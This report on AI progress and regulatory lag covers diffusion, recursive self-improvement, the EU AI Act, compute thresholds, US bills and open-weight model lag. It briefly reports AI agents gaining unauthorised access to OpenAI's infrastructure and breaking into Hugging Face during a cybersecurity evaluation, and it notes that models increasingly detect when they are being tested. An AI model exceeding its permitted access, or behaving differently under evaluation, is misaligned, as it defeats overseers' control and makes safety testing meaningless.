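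With so few noisy data points, a jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's Anthropic chart and got a good fit from a jump at the company's Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump with no change in slope fits badly. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's trend sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, in which case the industry has had one speed-up that reached the two companies at different times. None of these measures shows capability levelling off.

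### How smooth progress becomes sudden change

Steady improvement in models can still reach people abruptly. Suppose that a job has 50 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that an AI system's error rate per step starts at 5% and halves every year. Its chance of finishing the job is

p = (1 − error rate)^50

which goes from 8% to 28%, 53% and 73% in successive years. A person charges $100 for the job. Each AI attempt costs $40, including the time to check it, so repeating the job until it succeeds costs $40/p on average. That comes to $520 at first, $142 after one year and $75 after two. An employer has no reason to switch in the first year and a good reason by the second, although the error rate did nothing unusual in between. Other firms with similar costs will switch at about the same time.

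A forecast of the aggregate curve doesn't show where these thresholds are. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Release dates also make capability increase in steps for users. If capability doubles every four months and a developer releases a model every six months, users see jumps of 2.8 times. If the developer holds a model back for a year, users see an eightfold jump. The developer's own staff see something closer to a smooth curve.

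### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that society adapts to the use of AI, not to its invention. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from adoption and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital needs reliability that benchmark scores don't establish, and a firm may have to reorganise before a tool is much use. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. If AI spreads this way, society has decades to respond, even if laboratories invent new methods quickly.

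*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) lists historical precedents cited for the view that society adapts. American meatpacking and coal mining went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up, and contests between attackers and defenders, such as the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, reached a new balance without destroying the world.

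This theory can hold even if AI progress never stops, which makes it stronger than a simple one-shock argument. But it does require a cap on how much change reaches people each year, and a delay alone doesn't provide one. The lag equation implies that if use trails a frontier that doubles every year, use will eventually double every year too. With a cap, use would grow by at most a fixed amount each year, even while the frontier grew exponentially. Organisations may well have such a cap, since a hospital can retrain its staff only so often.

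Figures for 2026 show that access to AI spread quickly while its effects on work came more slowly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, while ChatGPT had passed 800 million in October 2025. In May, Thompson noted that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. Axios reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing in AI infrastructure. But output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its two-year range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are consistent with either a cap or a delay before the effects arrive.

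Experts have long expected a gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, against 2116 for the full automation of labour. Neither date is much use as a forecast now. The framing of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, but that shift is far smaller than the 69-year gap between the two dates.

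The speed limits on diffusion offer little protection against harms that need only a few users. A criminal gang can try a new model without retraining a workforce or passing a safety review. Some harms don't depend on diffusion at all, because they can happen without a model being released. OpenAI reported, for example, that in July 2026 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorised access to its research infrastructure.

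### Frictions that grow with speed

Anton Leicht's essay *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that fast progress tends to slow itself down. Rapid deployment forces a research company to become a large product company, which can damage the culture that made it inventive. It also takes computing power away from research, because customers need more chips as AI systems become more useful, while the supply in a given year depends on decisions that manufacturers and power companies made years before. The public may also resist rapid automation. Leicht contrasts weaving, where automation came suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, with agriculture, where it came slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work.

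The simplest version of the idea fits in one line. Let v₀ be the speed of progress without friction, and suppose that each unit of actual speed v causes k units of drag:

v = v₀ − kv, so v = v₀/(1 + k)

If k = 1, friction halves the speed of progress. No value of k brings it to zero, so progress continues. Only a backlash stronger than proportional drag, such as a ban, could stop it. If a law takes three years to pass, fast progress continues for those three years.

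Leicht's view would gain support if research slowed down at companies whose products had just become very popular, if customers took a growing share of computing power as models improved, and if rules that measurably reduced the pace followed periods of rapid progress. So far there is more sign of the backlash than of the slowdown. AP (2026) reported Anthropic's acceleration "amid slowdown calls", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

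Leicht conceded that the argument would weaken if AI sped up AI research, but was sceptical, partly because many groups with above-average engineers had made no major advances. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against that scepticism. Developers could also avoid public reaction by keeping new capabilities to themselves. Leicht answered that they need successful products to justify the enormous investment. That seems right over several years, but a company could still keep its internal models well ahead of its public ones for some months.

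### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Whether this accelerates depends on the strength of the loop, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for it. They work with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% increase in an input raises the output by 0.5%. Three of them matter:

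- e₁ is the effect of current algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find.
- e₂ is the effect of AI capability on the discovery of improvements.
- e₃ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

The total strength of the loop is

E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

If E is greater than 1, algorithmic progress speeds up even when staff and computing power stay constant, but below 1 its growth rate falls unless those inputs grow. For example, E is 0.8 if e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0.8 and e₃ = 0.5. If e₂ then rises to 1.4 because AI becomes more useful to researchers, E becomes 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas could run out faster than AI improves.

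Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research sustains itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Compounded over ten points, 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, while a self-sustaining loop requires about four times. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and that the return has been rising. Being below this threshold doesn't imply a plateau, because developers keep adding computing power. The loop could weaken later if AI lacks the judgement to choose research directions, or if experiments need more computing power than anyone has.

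Faster growth at one company does not show whether AI progress has become self-reinforcing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the acceleration compounds, which has not yet happened if nostalgebraist is right that each company had a single speed-up.

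### Plateaus and limits

A plateau in one training method is weak evidence of a plateau in AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and how the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's loss record refutes that view. Even in the years when pre-training seemed flat, reinforcement learning kept capability rising.

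Physical and economic limits are more serious. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could restrict that growth. It is hard to say when such limits would take effect, because better algorithms get more out of existing computing power. By their figures, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

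A ceiling on the skill of individual models wouldn't necessarily stop demand from growing. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a Google DeepMind paper on this possibility. If models stayed at human level but the number of running copies grew tenfold a year, 1,000 copies would become 100 million in five years. Firms and schools would also keep adopting existing capabilities after the frontier stopped advancing. Such a plateau would help institutions that respond to new skills long before it helped those that have to deal with volume.

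### The path behind each kind of harm

Different harms depend on different parts of this process, so a single forecast of AI progress cannot show how each harm will change over time.

| Harm | What sets the pace | Most likely path |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of jobs, schools and firms | Diffusion | Steady climb if organisations have a real cap on change, with local jumps as tasks become worth automating |
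| Help for a novice in making a known pathogen | One level of skill, then access to it | One step, followed by wider access |
| Mass fraud and floods of applications | Cost and number of users | Compound growth |
| Cyberattacks with the best available model | Frontier skill and release dates | Staircase with growing steps |
| Harm from AI systems inside a developer | Unreleased models | Compound growth, possibly accelerating, with no delay before release |

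The one-shock argument is strongest for the threat from a known pathogen at a fixed level of capability, though even there an open-weight model could permanently widen access. The path for jobs is less certain than it looks in the table. The need to reorganise now limits how fast firms change. If AI agents learn to do that work, the limit could rise along with capability, and workplaces would face compound growth too.

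## Regulation that catches up after the fact

Before a law can reduce a new harm, officials have to notice it and political groups have to agree that the state should act. Lawyers then draft the law, a legislature passes it, experts write the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and an authority enforces the result. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes treating the delay as over only once institutions change an enforceable duty, open a formal review or deliver funded support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

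### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem", in which successive waves of technical change, rather than a single shock, arrive faster than regulators can deal with them. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) shows how little time regulators now have before a product is widely used. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram took two and a half years, and ChatGPT took two months.

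Adam Thierer, writing in 2018 for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, blames both technology and government for regulation falling behind. He argues that inventors keep combining cheaper chips, sensors and software into new products, much as Ogburn described, and people soon rely on these products, so politicians find it hard to take them away. He also argues that governments keep adding new rules to old ones and lose the ability to adapt. If every new law makes the next one harder to fit in, the response time τ rises with each round of adaptation, whereas the lag equation treats it as constant.

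The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and households have built their routines around the technology, and changing it is expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

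A regulator dealing with a single invention may get a good moment to act, after the evidence arrives and before the technology becomes entrenched. Continuing change makes that moment harder to find. By the time there is good evidence about one model, people already depend on it, and developers have released a successor with hardly any evidence about its effects. The regulator then faces both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once, because the older model is hard to control and the dangers of the newer one are hard to predict.

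### The EU AI Act and the models of its day

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so a system for medical diagnosis or policing could count as high-risk and face strict duties, while one for less sensitive work would face few. The drafters avoided naming particular techniques so that the categories would last.

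According to Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), this scheme stopped working when ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. One model could help diagnose a patient, write a story and produce software, so regulators could not classify it by a single purpose. Even a generous reading of the draft could not solve this problem, and the European Parliament added a chapter that sets duties for general-purpose models regardless of how people use them.

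The table sets the law's progress beside the best models of the time. The durations are METR's 50% time horizons, rounded.

| Date | Step in the law | What the best models could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes rules based on purpose | GPT-3 wrote fluent text but managed only software tasks that take a person seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | Tasks of a few minutes |
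| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Tasks of ten to twenty minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Tasks of about two hours; gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Tasks of about twelve hours by February; in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |
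| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Unknown |

Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. Negotiators took 12 months to agree on a text and another six to adopt it formally. The Act entered into force about two months later. The duties on general-purpose models began a year after that, and the Commission could enforce them only after one more year. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

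More than half of those 44 months came after the legislators had finished, so a faster parliament could have shortened the delay by less than half. If demand doubles every year, a law that fully met demand at the start of the 44 months would meet about 8% of it when enforcement begins. The general-purpose chapter should do better, because it applies to later models as well as to those of 2022.

The high-risk duties have taken even longer. They were due to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were late. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026 according to The National Law Review, set the new dates shown in the table. The first high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the law was first proposed.

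If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 16-fold during the 16-month postponement for sensitive uses. In some cases, that figure exaggerates the harm from the delay. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate in 2027 much as it could in 2021, so a late rule against discrimination still addresses the problem. The delay does more harm where the danger grows as models become more capable.

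### The ban on nudification apps

EU lawmakers moved much faster against "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of women and children, and the public reacted fiercely. Lawmakers added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force about seven months later. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The response took eleven months, a quarter of the time between ChatGPT's release and enforceable rules for general-purpose models.

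Almost every step toward the EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps was relatively easy. A fake nude has an identifiable victim and an obvious cause, so nobody needed years of data to establish the harm. Few people were willing to defend the apps. The drafters could add two short points to the AI Act's existing list of forbidden practices, and an amending law was already going through Parliament. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP responsible for the amending law, with leading the effort.

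The wording also doesn't go out of date when image models improve, because it depends on what a system produces and whether the person depicted agreed. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions, which forbid AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

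How fast this response looks depends on the starting date. DeepNude, an app that did the same thing to photographs of women, became notorious in June 2019. Measured from then, the ban took seven and a half years. Choosing a starting date is an old difficulty with Ogburn's lags, and here it changes the answer by a factor of eight. The scandal made politicians act quickly, but only after many people had been harmed.

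Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps has barely begun. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must now have adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but fines based on turnover may do little to deter small operators outside Europe.

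### How a compute threshold decays

Several AI laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of operations (basic calculations such as one addition or multiplication). Legislators like such thresholds because developers can estimate the number before training starts and because the thresholds spare small companies. The law firm Cravath accepts the need for clear cutoffs but warns that lawmakers must choose the metric carefully. The number of operations does not directly measure what a model can do.

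Better algorithms and data weaken the link between the two. If a capability needs N₀ operations today and training becomes k times as efficient every year, then after t years the same capability needs

N(t) = N₀ / k^t

Ho and colleagues' estimate gives k = 6, and Patel and Han's much lower one gives about 1.9. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations at the start:

| Years later | Operations needed if k = 6 | Operations needed if k = 1.9 |
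|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |

After two years at the faster rate, a developer can match the capability with less than 3% of the operations that would trigger the law. Even at the slower rate, the developer needs only 28%.

American bills often set a high training threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington research institute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety information, both use 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

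The 10²⁶-operation threshold already misses some frontier models. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large part of the training. A reply to that post suggests that the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold.

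SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained one model above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the threshold, so a developer can release a powerful model below it without a report. After the disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

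Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their data. The change would be a level intervention. Dividing the threshold by ten postpones the problem by ln 10 / ln k years, which is about 15 months if k = 6 and three and a half years if k = 1.9. Amending a statute could easily take longer than 15 months.

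A legislature could instead write the decline into the law by lowering the threshold sixfold every year. The law would then keep covering models of a given capability, but within four years the threshold would be below the computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Universities and small firms could fall under rules meant for a few giant companies, and the regulator would have to supervise far more developers. Because a fixed threshold misses dangerous models and one that falls fast enough to catch them makes the law unmanageable, the threshold works best as a first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to test, then base their decisions on the results.

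For competitive reasons, developers usually don't disclose how much compute they use to train their models, so legislators can spend years debating a compute threshold without knowing which models exceed it.

### Rules designed to change

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. A regulator starts with limited information, watches what happens, and revises the rules in planned rounds. It must also expect companies to react to the rules, for example by finding ways around them. Legislators can build this flexibility into a law in several ways, each with a weakness.

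Principle-based duties set a goal, such as managing serious risks, and leave the method open. They suit a technology that improves within familiar categories. Broad wording doesn't help when change makes the categories meaningless, as ChatGPT did to the AI Act's classification by purpose. Schrepel identifies this limit and cites work suggesting that autonomous agents could unsettle the Act's categories again.

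Delegated updating lets an executive body change details of a law without passing a new one. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold this way, and the Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. But EU treaties allow such changes only to "non-essential elements" of a law, and the Commission cannot redefine "AI system" on its own. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission had asked only for the power to change the uses listed under eight high-risk areas, such as law enforcement, but in 2023 Parliament sought to let it change the areas as well. The final Act followed the narrower approach, so adding a ninth area requires new legislation.

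Scheduled review requires officials to reexamine a law after a set time. Under the AI Act, the Commission must assess the lists of forbidden practices and high-risk uses every year, and most other parts every four years. If changes in technology arrive at random times, the average wait for the next review is half the interval. On a four-year cycle that is two years, during which efficiency that grows sixfold a year would grow 36-fold. On an annual cycle the wait is six months, and efficiency would grow about 2.4-fold. Acting on the review takes additional time.

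Capability triggers impose duties once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however little computing power it took to train. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a mild version to SB 53. Developers would set capability thresholds, disclose when a model crosses one and document their response. Such a trigger does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it depends entirely on the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

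Sunset clauses end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. They keep obsolete rules from staying in force through neglect, but a useful rule can also lapse if legislators fail to act. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew the programme that required dangerous chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks, and the government lost its power to enforce those standards.

Schrepel checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria for adaptiveness. Nearly all of them schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, define indicators that could show when a rule needs to change. Only the Digital Services Act gives regulators something close to live data. None of the laws lets a national authority start a revision, so revisions depend on the Commission's attention.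 The AI Act does better than most because an expert board can recommend changes to its lists of high-risk and forbidden uses. Schrepel scored the laws' provisions, and it is too early to know how well those provisions work.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required richer countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. The treaty lets its members tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to stop using those chemicals entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Scientific panels reported regularly, and only a small number of companies made the chemicals. A tonne of a given chemical also did the same damage in 1996 as in 1987, whereas the same amount of AI training computation produces more capability every year.

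Regulators can fail to carry out scheduled reviews on time, even when the law requires them. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards every five years, but the agency kept its 1978 limit for lead until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court had ordered it to complete a review. A duty to review does little if the agency lacks the staff or the will to carry it out, and an AI regulator already short of both would also be tempted to postpone its reviews.

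### The case for slow law

Rules made quickly can be wrong, and the slowness that critics complain about saved the EU from a serious mistake with its AI Act. If the EU had adopted the Act before November 2022, the law would have been organised around single-purpose systems just as general-purpose models took over. Schrepel thinks that this structure would then have been hard to change, and that lawmakers could fix it only because the Act was still a draft.

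Thierer goes further and suggests that many supporters of innovation will see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit", because outdated rules arrive too late to do harm. The example in the Technology Liberation Front essay is the American government's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, which Thierer says became pointless once Firefox and Chrome competed with Microsoft's browser. But Microsoft agreed to settle in 2001, about three years before the release of Firefox and seven before Chrome, so the dates don't fit this account well. Even if competition did eventually solve the problem, it could do so because a browser monopoly is reversible, unlike the release of a pathogen.

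Slow procedures also give people a say. A parliament debates in public, hears from the people a law would affect, and answers to voters. Emborg accepts that wide powers for the Commission would sacrifice some of this democratic legitimacy, but notes that Parliament and the member states can block a delegated change or withdraw the power. Companies also need some stability. If officials can rewrite rules at will, firms cannot plan and enforcement may become arbitrary.

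These are good reasons to be slow about a law's basic structure, but weaker reasons to wait for more evidence, because lessons about one generation of AI may not carry over to the next. Legislators who had spent three years studying the chatbots of 2022 would still have known little about the agents of 2025. The EU's lucky delay also could not be a general policy, because a legislature that always waits for the next surprise never passes anything. A sensible compromise is for legislators to debate a law's goals and the limits of official power slowly, and to let officials change lists, thresholds and tests quickly within those limits.

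### The American bills of late 2026

The United States still has no federal law of this kind. On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act to set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate had bills for an AI kill switch, a safety regime and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

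*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main control | Status in early December 2026 |
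|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Democratic sponsor; no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Proposed in the Senate by a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

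The SAFE AI Act also contains a rate intervention, since it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to start again in the next one. If the bill became law in July 2027, which would be quick, most of it would apply from January 2029. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 15 during the 18-month wait alone.

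Some regulatory delay is hard to avoid because an agency has to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, and the companies it regulates pay those people far more. Congress could shorten the delay by funding the evaluators before it settles the rules they will enforce.

State legislatures and the White House have moved sooner. Illinois's SB 315 repeats the transparency duties of California and New York and adds outside audits. The state's House passed it unanimously and the governor promised to sign it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. An administration can set a deadline within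 weeks because it skips most of the steps that slow a statute. The next administration can cancel the policy just as quickly, as happened to Biden's order after 15 months.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a dangerous model by emergency order. This power suits continuing change because it does not depend on a list of capabilities that Congress drew up years earlier. But the Secretary would still need to know which model to halt, and the bill's own evaluators might not start work until a year and a half later.

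## Head starts for defenders and the time it takes to patch

Some defences need no new law. A software company can repair a flaw, and a hospital can store masks, as soon as somebody warns them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society often gets such a warning, because a dangerous capability appears first in a few companies' best models and reaches everyone else later. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare.

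### Toner's argument

Training the best model gets more expensive over time, but once someone reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. A government can therefore monitor the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete, far more easily than it can keep a given level of performance scarce. Toner compares trying to keep it scarce to nuclear arms control in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

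The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts temporary versions of these measures because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start earlier.

Continuing change weakens this argument less than most because the threats it concerns have fixed capabilities. A vaccine that works against a known virus in 2027 should still work in 2030, however capable AI has become by then.

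Toner doubts the strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil. A buffer could also end early if someone found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long dealt with tools that make criminals more powerful, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

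The idea of a fixed-capability threat fits software less well than it fits viruses. Toner treats an attack on a power grid as such a threat, but a program contains an unknown number of flaws, and a better model finds ones that its predecessor missed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then fixed 271 in a single version while testing Anthropic's next-generation model, Mythos Preview. Defenders who fix every flaw that today's best model can find are safe from that model and its equals, but only partly safe from its successor.

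### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get better performance from the same budget, so the biggest spenders usually discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead even as older ones spread.

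If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, somebody with budget B can reproduce a model that originally cost C after

t = ln(C/B) / ln k

years. Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in algorithms, combined with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years, makes k about 8.5. A $100 million model then comes within reach of a $1 million budget after 2.2 years and a $10,000 budget after 4.3. With Patel and Han's slower estimate for algorithms, the waits are 4.7 and 9.3 years.

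These waits would give defenders plenty of time, but they apply only to people who train their own models, as Pilz and colleagues assume in their simple version. Open-weight models remove the wait, because one well-funded company pays for the training and everybody with suitable hardware has the capability on the day it publishes the weights. Defenders' head start therefore depends mostly on how closely a few open-weight developers follow the frontier and when they choose to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk.

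Because of the performance effect, defenders may still have better models than attackers after the buffer ends, and can use them to detect attacks. Pilz and colleagues warn that this will not always help. For example, a very capable protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. In some tasks, extra performance eventually stops being useful. Followers then catch up, and the leader's remaining advantage is the computing power to run more copies. Developers may also fail to notice a dangerous capability before releasing a model, which would leave no buffer.

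### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers usually measure the buffer by taking a leading open-weight model and finding when closed models first scored as well. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses general benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the lag in hacking skill and overall capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, its American counterpart, assessed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

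| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models, general benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general capability index | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
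| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber capability index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Open models look closest to the frontier on public benchmarks, possibly because developers can train for questions they have seen. They also do better on short tasks than on long ones. In one of AISI's simulations, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

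AISI's overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, is down from the six to ten it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate for cyber is at the top of the new range. One likely reason is that closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match those improvements. Open models may be further behind on the hardest work. In July, American and British government testers tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off.

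Half a year is a reasonable head start to plan on for most cyber skills. Selected defenders can get more time if a developer gives them a model it withholds from the public, because Raschka's estimate counts only public models. Criminals can shorten the head start by stealing a model or buying access through a reseller. They also pay less once open models catch up. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

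### From a published fix to a working attack

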